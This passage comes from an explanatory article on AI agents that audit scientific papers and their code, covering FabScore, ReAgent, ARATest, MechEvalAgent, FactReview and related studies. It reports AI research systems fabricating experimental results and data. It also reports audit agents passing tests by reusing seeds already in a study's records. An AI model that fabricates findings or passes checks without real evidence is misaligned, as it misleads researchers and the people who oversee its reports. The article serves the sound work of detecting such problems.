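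Auditors especially need to keep unverifiable claims separate from false ones. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* reports a "claim drift rate" that combines the two. In one study by a system called InternAgent-1.5, the rate was 100% for claims about what the system had implemented, because all 16 claims lacked the records needed to check them. The auditors had confirmed no mismatches. The paper gives both counts, but someone who saw only the rate could easily think that the system had made everything up.

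The conference audit records separately whether the code produced output, what problems the agent ran into, and whether the output matched the paper, rather than combining these into a single verdict. A second agent checks this record against the evidence and decides whether the authors need to do anything. A person approves each request to the authors before it goes out. People also compared the regenerated plots with the originals, because the conference didn't trust the agent to judge the plots on its own.

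Separating whether an item ran from whether the authors needed to act proved useful. Of the 85 items without a successful run, 68 required nothing from the authors, for example because they had warned in their checklist that the full experiment would take hours. The agent still flagged three of the 48 items that did run as needing an explanation or fix from the authors. The audit led to 20 requests across ten papers, and reviewers eventually closed all of them, although some results remained unverified.

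A verdict is more useful if other people can check it. FabScore's agent has to give the command it ran, the relevant place in the code, the evidence it found and a short explanation. In the conference audit, if the second agent overrules the first, the record keeps both judgments and the reason for the change. An author who disagrees with the verdict can then look for the step that went wrong.

### What FabScore found

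Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to papers from four sources. Three were automated research systems: Sakana AI's first AI Scientist, MLR-Agent, and FARS. The fourth was Agents4Science, where people could help the AI authors.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Claims verified | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
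| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 10.0% |

FARS did far better than the rest, which Chen and colleagues attribute to more advanced models and a more sophisticated design. The AI Scientist started with fixed datasets and ready-made code, so it had fewer opportunities to go wrong than a system starting from nothing.

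The accepted conference papers look better than the rejected ones partly because FabScore could check so little of them. It left 68.5% of their claims undecided, compared with 16.5% for the rejected papers. Only about 12% of all claims in the accepted papers counted as fabricated, but among the claims FabScore could decide, the share was about 37%, compared with 64% for the rejected papers.

AI reviewers had also assessed the conference papers, but they flagged only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore found there. They caught about half of the data fabrications but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. In the reviews that caught something, the reviewers had usually noticed that the paper contradicted itself. They pointed to a mismatch between the paper and its code in only 4.1% of those reviews.

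This is a large gap, but the comparison favours FabScore. It used FabScore's own list of fabrications, so problems that only the reviewers noticed didn't count. A review also got credit for a claim only if it criticised that particular claim. A reviewer who wrote that the whole evaluation looked simulated might have identified the cause of fifty fabrications without getting credit for any of them.

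**Most of the fabricated results were found without a rerun.** Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with logs or other files already in the workspace. Another 10.2% (21 claims) conflicted with the output of a new run, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible. Comparing a paper with its own logs takes little effort, and these figures suggest that every audit of an AI-written paper should start with that comparison.

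These figures are a weaker measure of how useful reruns are. FabScore's agent reads before it reruns anything, so any fault that both reading and rerunning would have exposed counts as found by reading. The agent also couldn't finish some long experiments, and the 206 exclude wrong numbers that FabScore had already attributed to the data or the procedure.

### How much does a precise auditor miss?

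Before the full evaluation, Chen and colleagues tried two coding agents on 30 of the papers. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Two human experts checked each fabrication that an agent reported and agreed on a verdict.

Claude Code reported 144 fabrications, and the experts confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. Codex reported 337, and the experts confirmed 270, a precision of 80.1%. In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide whether the claim was fabricated.

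Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full evaluation because of its precision, which makes sense if a false accusation is the worst error an auditor can make. But Codex found 270 real faults in the same 30 papers, while Claude Code found 142. Claude Code therefore seems to have missed at least 128 faults, which puts its recall at 53% at most.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The experts checked only the faults that the agents reported, so nobody measured recall. The two agents may also have worked from different lists of claims, because in the FabScore code that chchenhui published on GitHub, the agent chosen for an audit also extracts the claims. If Codex split the same tables into more claims than Claude Code did, some of its extra faults would be the same problems counted more than once.

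Still, a difference this large probably isn't all due to counting. The overall fabrication rate of 21.2% is therefore probably too low, and some of the claims that FabScore verified, which the experts never examined, are probably wrong.

### Checking the method as well as the number

ReAgent checks a study in two ways, because a rerun can confirm a number that came from the wrong method. The static check compares the method, data and settings in the paper with those in the code, without running anything. The dynamic check runs the experiment and ends in one of four outcomes: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. "Blocked" means that something outside the claim prevents a proper test. In one study, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page instead, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It got a lower score than the paper reported but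 did not call this a mismatch.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on the 96 AutoSOTA repositories they could audit. To establish the right answers, they had Claude models suggest problems and then checked the repositories themselves. In 28 repositories, the code differed from the paper in a way a careful reader could find. The most common problem was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description, followed by leaks of test data or labels.

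Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of them had a mismatch between paper and code that an auditor comparing only numbers would have missed. ReAgent's static check caught seven of the eight. The mismatches it looks for can be subtle. One paper attributed its lower error to an extra model input, an estimate of how likely each person was to receive a treatment, but the code used a different technique. Anyone who built on that explanation would have relied on a claim the study never tested.

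ReAgent's static verdict was right for 78% of the 96 repositories. An auditor that passed every repository would have been right for 71%, so precision and recall are more informative. The published percentages imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, 23 of which had a real problem, which gives a precision of 59% and a recall of 82%. Codex, which used the same underlying model, flagged 66 and was right about 19. A third auditor, adapted from the work of Luo and colleagues, flagged 94.

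Since ReAgent and Codex used the same model, the difference probably comes from the procedure. An agent that has to match specific claims to code seems to raise fewer false alarms than one told only to audit a project. But Shen and colleagues also defined which kinds of problem counted, which may have helped their own system.

### Audits of 50 optimisation papers

Auditors can also check papers from established journals. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes audits of 50 papers in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. Half came from *Mathematics of Operations Research* and half from *Mathematical Programming Computation*. For each paper, AI agents produced an audit package that links the paper's claims to code, calculations, reruns and possible faults. An audit takes about 40 minutes.

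The agents first read the paper and list its claims, starting with the most important. They then rebuild the experiments from the paper's description and run the released code. Comparing the reimplementation with the rerun can expose steps that the paper left out. The agents also verify their findings before reporting them. For instance, an agent that thinks it has found a counterexample to a theorem must discard it if it violates the theorem's assumptions.

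The 50 packages contain 1,105 candidate findings, about 22 per paper. One paper claims that its method is 2.5 times as fast as another, but the released timings show that it is 1.32 times as fast. A routine that should find an exact minimum returns 3, although an exhaustive search finds 2. A program for checking benchmark answers accepts suboptimal solutions as optimal, and also accepts outputs that aren't numbers. Errors can also make results look less certain than they are. One paper divided by the wrong sample count, which made all its confidence intervals 41% too wide.

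Examples like these are easy to check by hand but may not be typical of the other findings. Udell says that the audits' precision and recall are not yet known, and plans to have authors and other experts judge the findings. Until then, 1,105 is a count of reported problems, and the number of real errors could be much smaller.

Udell's team had first tried the method on its own work, and the audit produced eight findings, five of them major. One finding concerned a benchmark of 66 problems. The code was written for data labeled −1 or 1, but some datasets used 0 and 1, or 1 and 2. This made ten of the problems degenerate, so they were not meaningful tests.

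## How does an auditor test a result by changing the code?

A rerun repeats the authors' mistakes, so an auditor also needs probes. A probe changes one of the authors' choices and leaves the rest alone, which shows whether the result depended on that choice. The auditor should decide before the run which outcome would count against the claim, because almost any number is easy to explain away afterwards.

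### Shuffled labels

Suppose a team has blood samples from 60 people, half of them ill, and measures 10,000 genes in each. It picks the 20 genes that differ most between the ill and the healthy, trains a program on 40 of the people, and tests it on the other 20. The program is right 90% of the time. An auditor shuffles the labels "ill" and "healthy" among the 60 people and reruns the whole analysis. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, because the labels are now meaningless. If it is still near 80%, the analysis can produce good scores from noise. That can happen here because the team picked its genes using all 60 people, including the 20 in the test.

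The auditor has to repeat the entire analysis after shuffling the labels, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises. If it kept the 20 genes the team had picked using the real labels and only retrained the program, accuracy would drop to 50% and the mistake would stay hidden.

A model can score high on shuffled labels by luck, so auditors repeat the shuffle many times. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled the labels 100 times for each of several models that diagnose dementia from brain recordings. One model scored 0.836 at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but averaged 0.503 with shuffled labels, where 0.5 is chance. Its p-value was 0.0099, or 1/101, so no shuffle scored as high as the real labels. Another model scored 0.670 at telling Alzheimer's from a different dementia. Its p-value was 0.099,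 or 10/101, so nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels, which is too many to rule out luck.

A study can still have a leak even if its score falls to chance. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks, treats the shuffle test as a diagnostic rather than proof, because a score can combine a real signal with a leak. The result also depends on how the labels are shuffled. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reusing published AI models, recommends shuffling the training labels. In the moth study, the program would then memorise random labels for the 400 duplicates, get about half of them right, and score about 50%, so the study would pass despite the leak. If the auditor shuffled the labels but kept both copies of each picture under the same one, the program would get all 400 duplicates and about half of the other 600 right, and its score of about 70% would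 reveal the leak.

### Inputs with a known answer

Suppose a program estimates from hospital records how much a drug lowers blood pressure. The auditor simulates records for 5,000 patients for whom the drug lowers it by exactly 6 points, adds random variation, and runs the program on them. It then repeats the test with 5,000 simulated patients for whom the drug does nothing. The program should report about 6 for the first group and about 0 for the second. If it reports 6 for both, its estimate for the real patients is not evidence that the drug works.

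*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a system that writes code to analyze cause and effect. Before running the code on real data, the system tests it on synthetic data with a planted effect and on up to three datasets that each violate one of the method's assumptions. The code must recover the effect and detect the violations. The agent that writes the code cannot see the planted values.

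On 33 benchmark questions, the extra testing did not consistently bring the system's estimates closer to the benchmark's than those of a single script written by Claude Opus 4.6. The testing did make the system more cautious, so it more often gave no confidence interval or declined to call an effect causal. The system never got the direction of an effect wrong and the script did so once, but that difference is too small to mean much. The probe also finds only problems that someone thought to put in the invented data. For example, a program that mishandles duplicates will pass if the invented patients include no duplicates.

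### Changes that should make no difference

Often nobody knows the right answer, but an auditor may still know how the outputs of two runs should relate. Suppose a program forecasts floods from rainfall records. Converting the records and every threshold in the code from millimetres to inches should not change the forecast. If it does, at least one of the runs is wrong. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as checking relations that must hold between several runs, instead of comparing one run with an expected output. If training involves chance, only a change larger than the usual variation between runs counts against the result.

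Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, combined this probe with shuffling to test an AI analyst, OpenAI's Codex. For each of 11 datasets, they asked Codex a yes-or-no question 100 times and had it answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They varied things that should not matter, such as by renaming columns, adding irrelevant ones, or telling Codex that the answer was surely yes. They then repeated the test on data with every column shuffled.

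On five datasets, the agent consistently said yes, and its answers on real data differed clearly from those on noise. On another five, it leaned towards no. On the last, about schools, it averaged 55.8, a weak yes, but its answers overlapped with those on noise by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewolinski and colleagues had set the limit at 0.2, so they did not accept the yes. Someone who asked the agent only once could easily have got a confident answer.

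### Removing the part that is said to matter

Suppose a team adds a weather module to a program that predicts bus delays, and credits the module with raising accuracy from 80% to 86%. An auditor removes the module, retrains the program and gets 85.8%. The improvement is real, but almost none of it came from the module. Perhaps the team trained the new version for longer. The auditor retrains the program because one that learned to rely on a module may do much worse when the module is removed, even if it could have done just as well by learning without it from the start.

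Choosing the right part to remove takes some understanding of the method. *AblationBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this. In one part, models plan ablations for 83 papers, and the benchmark compares their plans with 230 ablations that people extracted from those papers. In another, models identify ablations that a submitted paper lacks. Both parts grade only the plan, so they don't show whether a model could carry out the experiments.

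### Other seeds, data and choices

If a paper reports that method A beats method B by 84.3% to 84.0% with one random seed, an auditor can try ten seeds. If each method wins five times, there is no reason to prefer A. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested the effect of changing seeds across 2,047 datasets. With random forests, a common machine learning method, changing only the seed reversed which algorithm looked better 10.4% of the time. Logistic regression, which uses no randomness in that setup, gave the same result every time.

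An auditor can test how far a finding extends by trying it on new data or new models, and MechEvalAgent does both. A failure counts against the claim only if the original paper stated or implied that the finding would hold in those cases. A program trained to identify moths in British photographs may fail on photographs from Brazil, but that doesn't make its reported accuracy on British ones wrong.

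An auditor can also vary the decisions behind a statistical analysis, such as whom to exclude and which other factors to adjust for. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of these decisions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents do this for ten studies from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices, a second removed the statistically invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, a third ran the rest, and a fourth checked the work. Each study took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

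The agents first reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, so rerunning the code would not have revealed any problems. In nine papers, a main result kept its direction in at least 64% of the valid combinations. But a main result stayed statistically significant in more than half of the combinations in only two papers. Five papers described their findings as robust in ways that their own data did not support.

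Other studies give very different figures. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covered 324 papers and found that, on average, only 25% of combinations supported the published claim. Its agents reproduced just 42% of the main estimates and used different data for some claims, so differences from the original analyses may explain part of the low figure. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Dickerson and Lam (2026) examined 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. Their agents flagged only 9.5% of fully reproduced findings as possibly depending on a questionable choice.

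None of these figures is an error rate, because a result that holds under only one choice out of ten may still be correct if that choice was the best one. A claim is weakened if its result disappears under a choice at least as reasonable as the authors', and deciding which choices are reasonable still takes judgment.

### Edge cases and suspected bugs

Edge cases are unusual inputs that programmers tend to forget, such as an empty file, a missing value or the same patient entered twice. Suppose a script marks a model's answer wrong only if it contains certain words. It will mark a blank answer as correct, and an auditor can show this by giving it 100 blanks and getting a score of 100%. The auditor then has to count the blanks in the study itself. If the model left 30 of 200 questions blank, the published score is too high, but if it answered all of them, the bug didn't affect the score.

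A small test can settle whether a suspected bug exists. *VIBEPASS* (2026) defines such a test as a valid input and its expected output. The test exposes a fault if the suspect program gives a different output while an accepted program gives the expected one. Research code rarely comes with an accepted program, so the auditor usually has to get the expected output from the paper's formula, a standard library or a calculation by hand. For example, an auditor that suspects a script computes medians wrongly can run the script on 1, 2, 3 and 10. The median is 2.5, so if the script prints 3, it has a bug.

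Some bug-finding systems report a bug as genuine only if a test triggers it. The system described in *FM-Agent* (2026) writes and runs a test for each suspected bug. If a fixed number of attempts all fail to trigger the bug, the system marks it as unconfirmed. This reduces false alarms but can also discard real bugs that are hard to trigger.

Many of an auditor's suspicions are too vague to test. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an auditor objected to 20 programs that had passed all their tests. When run on the inputs mentioned in the objections, two programs gave different outputs from the reference solution, so those objections had probably found something the tests missed. Nine programs matched the reference on every input. The objections to the other nine contained no valid input to try.

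Agents may also look for the wrong bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 ordinary software projects and asked a panel of AI judges to demonstrate each reported bug on realistic input. The judges confirmed about 85% of the sampled findings, and a person who graded some of them blind agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts, excluding undecided cases. But 13.9% of the bugs the agents reported involved mishandled extreme or empty values, compared with 9.1% of the bugs the projects' own developers fixed. An auditor of research code could likewise fill its report with edge cases that never occur in the data.

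The test itself can be wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes test programs that print "BUG FOUND" because the check inside them is mistaken, and adds a separate validation step to catch these errors. Tests can also pass when the code is wrong, so *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. If an auditor flips a sign in the central formula and every test still passes, the tests probably don't cover that formula, although some deliberate changes don't affect the output.

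Once a test has confirmed a bug, the auditor can fix it in a copy of the code and rerun the study to see how much of the published result depended on the bug.

### An in-depth audit of a transistor paper

Pizzi and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2016) simulated transistors in which the current flows through a single layer of arsenic or antimony atoms. The gate, which switches the current on and off, was 5, 6 or 7 nanometres long. They concluded that all the devices would carry enough current to meet the targets in the semiconductor industry's roadmap. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to audit this paper in depth, alongside a broader study of 111 physics papers.

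Before the audit could start, a human and an agent spent about a week of intense debugging to repair the simulator that calculates the current. It dated from 2016 and relied on an old version of Python. Several bugs partly cancelled each other out for the device shapes in the paper, so some results looked nearly right. Simulating other shapes exposed the problem. An auditor that stopped once its numbers matched the paper would have gone on to use a faulty simulator.

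A new agent then received the paper and the repaired software, and was told to write down its concerns about the physics before using any tools. It listed 14. In an earlier trial, an agent that read about the tools together with the paper had listed only 5, mostly things the tools could easily calculate. The comparison covers only one paper, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. But the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it makes sense to list possible problems before considering which are easy to check.

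The agent's most serious finding was about the metal contacts that carry current into the transistor. Pizzi and colleagues had assumed that the contacts had no resistance. They acknowledged that this made their currents an upper limit, but did not work out how much it mattered. Resistance at the contact uses up some of the voltage that should switch the transistor on, which reduces the current to

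I = I₀ / (1 + gR),

where I₀ is the current with perfect contacts, R is the contact resistance, and g measures how strongly the current responds to the gate voltage. For the 5-nanometre arsenic device, I₀ was 33% above the target, so the current falls to the target when gR = 0.33. The paper's own figures imply that g is about 10,600 siemens per metre. The device therefore misses the target if R exceeds about 31 ohm-micrometres, the usual unit for such contacts.

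According to Huang, the lowest resistance measured for a contact to a material this thin was 123. With that contact, the current would be only about 58% of the target. The limit on resistance rises to 77 for the 6-nanometre device and 125 for the 7-nanometre one. Huang concludes that the 5-nanometre claim fails, the 6-nanometre claim is marginal and the 7-nanometre claim is robust. "Robust" seems generous, since 125 is barely above the record of 123. The agent's own write-up used a lower record of about 50, which would still rule out the 5-nanometre device but not the 6-nanometre one.

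The agent got this finding by applying a textbook formula to numbers in the published table. That required no new simulation, so a referee with a calculator could have found it too. Running code mattered more for the next concern, which turned out to be mistaken.

Because the method Pizzi and colleagues used tends to underestimate the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, the agent recalculated the gap with a more accurate method and reran the whole device simulation. It expected a larger gap to make the transistor switch off more sharply. The gap grew by 69%, but the current when switched on fell by only 4%, and the transistor switched off less sharply, needing about 12% more voltage to cut the current tenfold. Adjusting the gate to keep the leakage current the same had offset most of the larger gap's effect. The agent recorded that its expectation had been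 wrong, and the result supported the paper's figures for the current. An auditor that only read the paper might well have reported the band gap as a serious flaw.

The agent also ran an experiment that was missing from the paper. Pizzi and colleagues had shown how the arsenic transistor responds to heavier doping, which adds charge carriers next to the gate, but not how the antimony one does. With three times the doping, the antimony device needed 4.1 times as much voltage to cut the current tenfold, while the arsenic device needed 2.2 times as much. The original paper gave about 1.5 times for arsenic, so the repaired software exaggerates the effect, and the comparison between the two materials is more reliable than either number.

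The referees raised 21 concerns about this paper in their reports, which *Nature Communications* publishes but the agent was not allowed to see. By Huang's count, two of the agent's 14 concerns matched a referee's, two were loosely related and ten were new, including the contact resistance and the antimony doping. Most of the referees' other points were about explanation, context or presentation, which the agent was not instructed to assess. The referees also saw earlier drafts, and the authors had dealt with some of their concerns in the published version that the agent read.

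A second agent checked the audit, refined the contact calculation, and wrote a six-page comment in the style of a journal submission. It toned down the first agent's verdict that the paper's claims were falsified. It also misinterpreted its own calculation of how the arsenic layer vibrates. It drew a straight line through results at three wavelengths, and took the line's negative frequency at very long wavelengths as a sign that the layer was unstable. The true curve bends there, so a straight line would come out negative even for a stable layer. The agent's checks missed this error, but a human reviewer of Huang's paper found it by reading, along with several inaccurate citations. Huang corrected the interpretation and kept the overall conclusion, which rests on the contacts and the doping.

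### Turning claims into tests

The agents in the transistor audit chose their own tests and judged the results themselves. An auditor with that freedom can change its standard after seeing the numbers, even without meaning to. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a tool meant to prevent this by fixing the meaning of a claim before it checks any evidence.

The idea comes from property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input and lets the computer search for exceptions. For example, reversing a list twice should always restore the original. In ARATest, an agent writes a declaration for each claim, specifying what to compare, in which cases, and how large a difference counts. Fixed code then gives the verdict. For a claim about every case in a set, the verdict is "violated" if any case clearly fails, "holds" if every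 case succeeds, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

An auditor's verdict can depend on which cases the test covers. One paper claims that a new measure predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than the standard measure does, on four named datasets. Its table includes a fifth dataset where the standard measure does better, but the paper explicitly excludes that dataset from the claim. An auditor who carelessly tested all five would wrongly reject the claim.

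ARATest can check a claim against the paper's own tables without running any research code. He et al. tried this on 243 claims and could write faithful, checkable declarations for only 54. Of those, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two violations were errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. One paper reported an 8.4-fold speedup where its own table gave 8.66. Four other violations came from the agents' conversion of papers into a structured format, so a violation does not always mean that the paper is wrong.

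An auditor can have an agent run a paper's code to produce new evidence. The agent first has to reproduce the reported result. It can then use new seeds, reorder the data, use data that contains no real effect, or change a setting. Each test needs a control with a predictable outcome, such as a label shuffle that must lower the score. Without a control, a test could pass because the agent's change never took effect.

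In six such tests on code from two papers, four claims held and two were inconclusive. One inconclusive test revealed that the released code for MMD-FUSE, a method for deciding whether two sets of data differ, uses a different value for one setting than the paper gives. Switching to the paper's value made the method detect a difference 4.2 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 5.3). The setting clearly had an effect, but the test could not show whether the effect exceeded the 5-point change that He and colleagues had decided beforehand to tolerate. In the other inconclusive test, reordering the data changed a score slightly, and nobody had specified in advance how much change was acceptable.

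A failed run does not refute a claim in ARATest, because the agent may have set up the experiment badly. He et al. treat it as feedback for a person or another agent to investigate. A pass supports a claim only in the cases that the test covered, and one more case could overturn it. The declaration might also leave out the hard cases. In this study, AI reviewers rather than people checked the declarations.

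A test can pass without producing new evidence. In a later trial, agents ran the tests without human review, and only 7 of 60 scheduled runs produced a complete report. Four batches of runs on MMD-FUSE passed, but in three of them the agent had reused a seed or data order already in the study's records.

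## Do auditors find more flaws when they may run the code?

Auditors probably find more flaws when they can run the code, but the comparisons so far provide stronger evidence that they make fewer false accusations. Much of the improvement in finding flaws comes from giving auditors the code and logs to read along with the paper, before they can run anything.

A clean test would have the same auditor check the same studies once with permission to run code and once without, and count the known flaws it found each time. Most comparisons also change something else, such as which files the auditor can open, or measure something other than the number of flaws found.

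### MechEvalAgent with and without execution

Bai and colleagues came fairly close to a clean test with MechEvalAgent, their auditor for interpretability research. They collected 30 studies, 20 of them produced by an AI research agent. Half of those 20 retested published findings, and half explored open questions, such as how a language model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had published the other ten.

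MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of about 20 items, each of which a study passes or fails. The coherence items check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the study reports any measure of uncertainty. The reproducibility items require each piece of code to run and compute what the study describes. They also require a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report to get results within 5% of the original. The generalisability items require the finding to hold in at least one example on a new model and one on new data. MechEvalAgent audits every study three times, and a study that fails an item in any audit fails that item overall.

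Three people, all authors on the paper, audited the studies with the same checklist and also reran the code. Each study had only one human judge. The human audits took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-made studies and about an hour for the human-made ones.

MechEvalAgent found 67 (77%) of the 87 failures that human evaluators found, and reported 51 others. If the evaluators were right about the 67, its precision is between 57%, if none of the 51 are real, and 100%, if all of them are. The evaluators rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that they accepted most of the 51, but they were rating their own tool.

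Some of the 51 extra failures may also be trivial. One item penalises redundant code, and MechEvalAgent failed studies that repeated a block of code instead of using a reusable function. The human reviewers usually did not fail studies for this. They and MechEvalAgent agreed on this item in only 30% to 40% of studies, so it could account for about 20 of the extra failures. The total is uncertain, because an appendix gives an average of about 4.6 extra failures per study, which would make 137.

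To measure the effect of running code, Bai and colleagues tested two weaker versions of MechEvalAgent. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole project but not run anything. The full version agreed with the people on more than 80% of checklist items, while the weaker versions averaged about 45%.

Agreement with people doesn't measure recall, the share of flaws an auditor finds, so the large gain in agreement from running code may overstate the benefit. The 30 studies have roughly 600 checklist items in total, and people marked 87 failures. If each failure is one item, an auditor that passed every item without looking would have agreed with the people about 85% of the time and found no flaws.

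The weaker versions instead failed too many items. Both disagreed with the people on about 55% of items, more than missed failures could explain. The version that couldn't run code judged ten items per study, or 300 in total, so even if it had missed all 87 failures, it would have disagreed with the people on only 29% of items. The version that read only the report judged more items, so missed failures could explain even less of its disagreement. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from items that these versions wrongly failed.

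Bai and colleagues don't report how many of the 87 failures the weaker versions found. The number could be higher than 67, since an auditor that gives nearly everything a failing verdict will catch most of the real failures. The experiment therefore shows that running the code made the verdicts much more accurate, but not that it revealed more flaws.

The checklist probably caused some of the false accusations. Its items include whether the results stay stable over several runs and whether the software environment can be restored. An auditor that can't run anything often can't tell, but the only answers allowed are "pass" and "fail", whereas FabScore's agent could answer that there was insufficient evidence. The comparison also leaves out the coherence items for the version that read the whole project, because the full version doesn't need to run code for those either. That is a sensible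 way to isolate the effect of running code, but the 45% then partly reflects the items on which an auditor that only reads the code is at the greatest disadvantage.

### A correlation from 20 examples

One of the 51 extra failures comes from an AI-made study of how a language model completes acronyms such as "CEO". The study identified the parts of the model that seemed to complete the acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 to measure how well those parts explained the model's behaviour. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and got 0.72, which was outside the 5% tolerance. The study's code had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent followed the study's instructions and used them all. The report didn't mention the smaller sample, and the human judge noticed nothing wrong.

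The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 may mean very little. If the measure is a Pearson correlation, the most common kind, Fisher's transformation gives an approximate margin of error. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n examples. With r = 0.66 and n = 20, z is 0.79 and its standard error is 0.24. The 95% interval for z is therefore about 0.32 to 1.27, which corresponds to correlations from 0.31 to 0.85. A value of 0.72 is well inside that range, so chance could explain the whole gap.

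The flaw is that the study used 20 examples without saying so. A careful reader could have found the instruction in the code that keeps only the first 20, but it is easy to overlook in a large project. The auditor had a reason to look for it because a number didn't match.

Running the code also doesn't help with every flaw. The people found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of how models handle instructions in several languages, the report presented one neuron's support value of +0.13 as applying to the whole task, but the value came from translation alone. It was correct for translation, so the auditor had to notice that the report had applied it too broadly.

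### When a run changes the verdict

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often evidence from a run affects an auditor's conclusions. Its system, also called FactReview, extracts the main claims from a machine learning paper, compares them with related work, and runs the paper's code if there is any. It may make up to three rounds of repairs to get the code running, but it can't change the method, the data or the evaluation. It then labels each claim "supported", "partially supported", "in conflict" or "inconclusive".

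Yue and colleagues tested the system on 35 papers, and evidence from running code affected the labels more than any other single source. Removing that evidence changed 17.0% of the labels, compared with 8.4% for a separate retrieval step that looks up related papers and 5.7% for the system's literature search and reading. When the system had only the manuscript, 26.1% of the labels changed.

The effect was probably even larger among the papers that had code to run. Only 20 of the 35 papers did, and only 13 of those produced evidence that the system could match to a claim. FactReview extracted 435 claims, so the 17.0% whose labels changed is about 74 claims. At the average number of claims per paper, the 20 papers with code would have had about 250. If all the changes were in those papers, running the code changed roughly 30% of their labels.

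Running the code might correct a wrong label, make a correct one wrong, or replace one wrong label with another, and the paper doesn't report how often each happened. It describes the 17.0% as the share of labels that changed and, in an appendix, as a drop in accuracy. Both can be right only if every changed label was correct with the evidence from the run and wrong without it. The two sets of figures are also identical for the other sources of evidence, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.

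Few of the changes exposed a false claim. FactReview labelled only four of its 435 claims "in conflict", so the runs directly contradicted at most four. Most of the other changes probably involved claims that looked weaker without a run to back them up. The runs confirmed 79 of the 96 claims they could test, which fits this explanation. The label "partially supported" may hide some flaws, since a claim gets it if it holds on one dataset but not on another.

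Confirming true claims saves reviewers time and spares authors unfounded complaints. But FactReview couldn't have shown a large gain in catching false claims, because there were almost none in the papers it checked. People had labelled 463 claims in those papers as a reference and marked only 0.6% of them, or about three, as in conflict with the evidence.

The benefit of running code also depends on how good the agent is at it, because an agent that often fails to get the code running has little more evidence than one that only reads it. Yue and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and tried six models on 12 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the check in 83% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 42%. Twelve cases are too few to rank the models exactly.

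### OpenAI's code reviewer

The largest deployed auditor among these comparisons checks ordinary software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own code and offers to customers. Earlier reviewers typically saw only the lines that a programmer had added or removed. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the project and run code.

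The model got both abilities at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Access to the project could easily account for much of the improvement. Suppose a programmer changes a function to return a distance in kilometres instead of miles. The change looks fine by itself, but another file still treats the number as miles. A reviewer that can open that file can see the problem without running anything.

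Trębacz and colleagues care about false alarms because programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. They want it to report the findings with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a report takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. Sending a report that has a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At a 10% chance, the result is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the auditor should not send the report. If a quick test can raise the chance from 10% to 50%, the report becomes worth sending. Running the code can therefore be valuable even if the auditor suspects the same bugs as before.

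Extra computation may explain part of the benefit. An auditor that runs code usually works for longer and produces more text, and the same team found that a larger thinking budget helps by itself. Their reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs even on a small budget, and the additional budget mostly reduced false alarms. Fewer false alarms are also the main improvement in MechEvalAgent's comparison. A fair test would give the auditor that only reads the code as much time to think as the other auditor spends on its runs.

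### How much an auditor can find by reading

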